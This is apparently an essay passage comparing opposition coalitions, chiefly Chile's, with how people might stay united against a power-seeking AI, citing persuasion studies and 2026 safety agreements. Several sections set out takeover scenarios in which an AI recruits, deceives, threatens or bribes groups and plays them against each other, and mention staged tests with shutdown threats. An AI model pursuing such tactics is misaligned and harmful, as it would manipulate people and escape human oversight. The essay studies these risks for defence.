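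Presidents also often appointed a minister and deputy minister from different parties to the same ministry, which let the partners monitor each other. No president could run for immediate re-election, so the partners never had to wait long for another chance at the presidency. The coalition chose its candidate in primaries in 1993 and 1999. Ricardo Lagos lost the first to a Christian Democrat, stayed in the coalition, and won the second and then the presidency. Odinga and Anwar had no comparable assurance that they would get a turn at leading the government.

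These arrangements weakened over time. In 2009 Marco Enríquez-Ominami, a young Socialist deputy, complained that party leaders had closed the nomination to newcomers. He ran as an independent and won 20 percent, and the Concertación lost the run-off. Its parties formed a new coalition with the Communists and regained the presidency four years later. But in 2017, in the first election after Chile replaced its two-seat districts with a more proportional system, the Christian Democrats ran on their own.

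## What carries over to human unity against a manipulative AI

Chile's coalition governed for twenty years, partly because its old enemy was still powerful. Some writers on AI safety think people may one day have to stay united against an AI system that seeks power against human wishes. Such a system might make private offers to some groups, inflame rivalries or recruit allies, much as autocrats do. Nobody has documented an AI system doing this to take power, so any lessons from opposition coalitions rest on analogy.

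### The scenario and the doubts about it

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, compares a possible AI takeover to the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors for the final assault on the Aztec capital. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo suggests imagining an AI takeover as "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the advisers end up in charge. The advisers would need somewhat better strategy and diplomacy than their opponents, but no miraculous weapons. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

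Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists ways AI systems might recruit people, including deception, threats and "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. Karnofsky assumes the systems have hostile aims and asks only whether they could win.

Such a promise raises the commitment problem in an extreme form, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. Suppose the AI system wins if even one group accepts its offer. Let u be the chance that all the other groups refuse, T the value of keeping people in control, B the promised reward and k the chance that the system keeps its word. A group does better to refuse when

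u × T > k × B

If T = 100, B = 50 and k = 0.2, the group should refuse as long as u is above 10 percent. If the system also pays 30 in advance, the group should refuse only if u is above 40 percent. A group may therefore accept an offer it wishes nobody would accept, because it expects someone else to give in first.

Many companies and governments will have AI systems, which might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems worked together against people. But people could use divide and rule too, by offering one system something for exposing the others.

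It is also unclear whether any such opponent exists. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that many of the most worrying examples of AI misbehaviour come from staged tests, in which researchers give a model a goal and then add conflicting instructions or a threat of shutdown. These tests show what a model can do under pressure, but they do not establish that the systems people use every day have malicious aims.

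### How persuasive AI is

An AI system that tried to divide people would have to be persuasive, and researchers have tested how persuasive AI models can be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Using information about the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point, on average, on a 100-point scale of agreement.

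The small effect of personal information is mildly reassuring, because a manipulative AI would have to tell each group something different to set them against each other. But offering a party or an army something it badly wants is much more powerful than adapting an argument about taxes to one voter.

Newer models have beaten skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. AI wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised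 about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. But when the researchers recontacted participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Changing what people think may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

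AI could also use many false identities at once. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI agents that maintain separate personas, coordinate and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. They warn that such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular, or feed each community a different version of events to "keep groups apart", though they present these harms only as possibilities. Russia's human-run Twitter campaign in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still found no proof that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use.

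None of the persuasion experiments tried to break up an alliance. The participants were volunteers talking to a stranger for a few minutes, and the researchers chose the goal. Leaders who have worked together for years may be harder to turn against each other. The results show that AI can persuade people very effectively for whoever directs it, but they do not show that an AI would choose such a goal itself or pursue it for months.

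### Partial unity in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list made that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

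The statement says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories disagree about much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design the arrangements themselves before the government steps in. Like Chile's No vote, the statement let people unite without settling what should come next, because it asks for the means to slow down but leaves open when to use them.

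The Paris Call of 9 November went further, because governments and companies signed it. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, but found no shared risk limits. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the same day, listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Late signatures may explain some of the difference, since the text remained open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026).

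The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the July statement. These absences may matter more than a party staying out of an electoral coalition and splitting the vote, because a company outside a safety agreement could build the dangerous system itself.

### Which political lessons might apply

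Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between people who want to restrict AI and an industry that wants to replace human workers. The industry is the one trying to divide its opponents in this model, but the reasoning could also apply to an AI system. The two sides fight a series of battles, and each loses once all its parts have fallen. If the movement has m parts, its opponent has n parts and s times the movement's resources, the movement wins with probability

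q = (1 − r^m) / (1 − r^(m+n)), where r = sm/n

A united movement wins 33 percent of the time against a united opponent with twice its resources, while a movement in two parts wins 24 percent of the time and one in four parts 12.5 percent. Against an opponent with only a quarter of its resources, a movement in two parts wins 86 percent of the time and a united one 80 percent. Against the stronger opponent, going from two parts to one adds less than ten points to the chance of winning, so members gain only if victory is worth more than about ten times what they give up to unite. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

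The political record suggests that partners could agree on what they will refuse before anyone makes them an offer. The statistical evidence that offers divide oppositions is fairly good, since African presidents who had given opponents cabinet posts faced more candidates at the next election. The evidence that a prior agreement helps is much weaker. Yemen's alliance negotiated as a bloc in 2009 and survived, but Malaysia's opposition had a consensus rule and broke up anyway, because there was no penalty for breaking the rule. An agreement about AI would therefore need specific limits and penalties for crossing them, which the Paris Call lacks.

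Only a few cases support the idea of making side deals visible. Serbia's Zajedno alliance suffered when its leaders' secret meetings with Milošević became known, and PAS's partners in Malaysia learned of its bill too late to stop it. Secrecy clearly damaged trust, but openness might not have saved either alliance. Companies and governments could promise to tell one another about any offer an AI system makes them. They would also need a way to check these reports, because someone could fabricate evidence of a deal as easily as a video of a politician.

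The case for independent fact-checking is stronger. Parallel counts helped oppositions prove that they had won in Chile and Serbia, though Venezuela's did not remove Maduro. Checking would be especially important with AI, because participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell when the AI was making false claims. They would have needed to check those claims without relying on the same AI system. Schroeder and colleagues add that agreement among many voices is good evidence only if the voices are independent.

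Inspectors also need funding that the party they inspect cannot cut off. Arriola found that coalitions were more common where business had freer access to credit. This gives some support, but causation is disputed and the finding concerns politicians rather than inspectors. The Georgian election monitor whose money was frozen is a closer parallel, though it is only one case. The Paris Call advocates independent evaluation but does not specify who should pay for it.

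Insiders can help too. Ruling parties that suffered defections were more likely to lose power, though this may partly be because ministers tend to leave when a ruler is already weak. The comparison with AI companies is loose because a minister brings voters, while an employee mainly brings information. Employees may see a dangerous system before anyone else, but nearly a quarter of the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. In Paris, governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

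Partial success may be dangerous. In Samet's data, democracy declined after near-wins, although some of those may have been stolen victories. An AI company has already faced punishment for holding to its limits, though from a government rather than an AI system. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company would not let the military use its technology for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed the letter, declaring "We Will Not Be Divided". Partners who expect such pressure could agree in advance to turn down any business that one of them loses by holding to its limits.

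### Where the comparison fails

An election gives an opposition a date to prepare for and a result that can prove it has won. People facing an AI system would have neither, so they might argue for years about whether it was time to act, and afterwards they could not be sure they had succeeded.

Autocrats depend on police and officials, who can stop obeying. In Kokotajlo's scenario, an AI system depends on people too, because it uses those who obey it against those who do not. Persuading the people who obey to refuse might therefore still work. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems could eventually control enough military equipment to overpower everyone. The political lessons would therefore be most useful early, while power stations and computer factories still needed human workers.

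Pinochet controlled Chilean television, but opposition poll watchers could still report their vote counts to Santiago. If people relied on an AI system to carry, translate or summarize their messages, they might not know what their partners had really said. Meeting in person would help, but hundreds of organizations in different countries could not meet often.

The greatest difference is that voters know who their ruler is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including the manipulation of human operators, but people could still disagree about what they were seeing. False alarms would also do harm. A government could exaggerate the threat to silence its critics, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that false claims that people are bots could discredit them.

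Uniting too closely could even make a takeover easier. A single court ruling dissolved Cambodia's merged opposition party. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and gave orders through him. In Yucatán, by contrast, many Maya families each ruled a small territory, and the Spanish never controlled the whole peninsula. People who want to limit AI may therefore be safer if they agree on common rules but leave separate institutions to enforce them.
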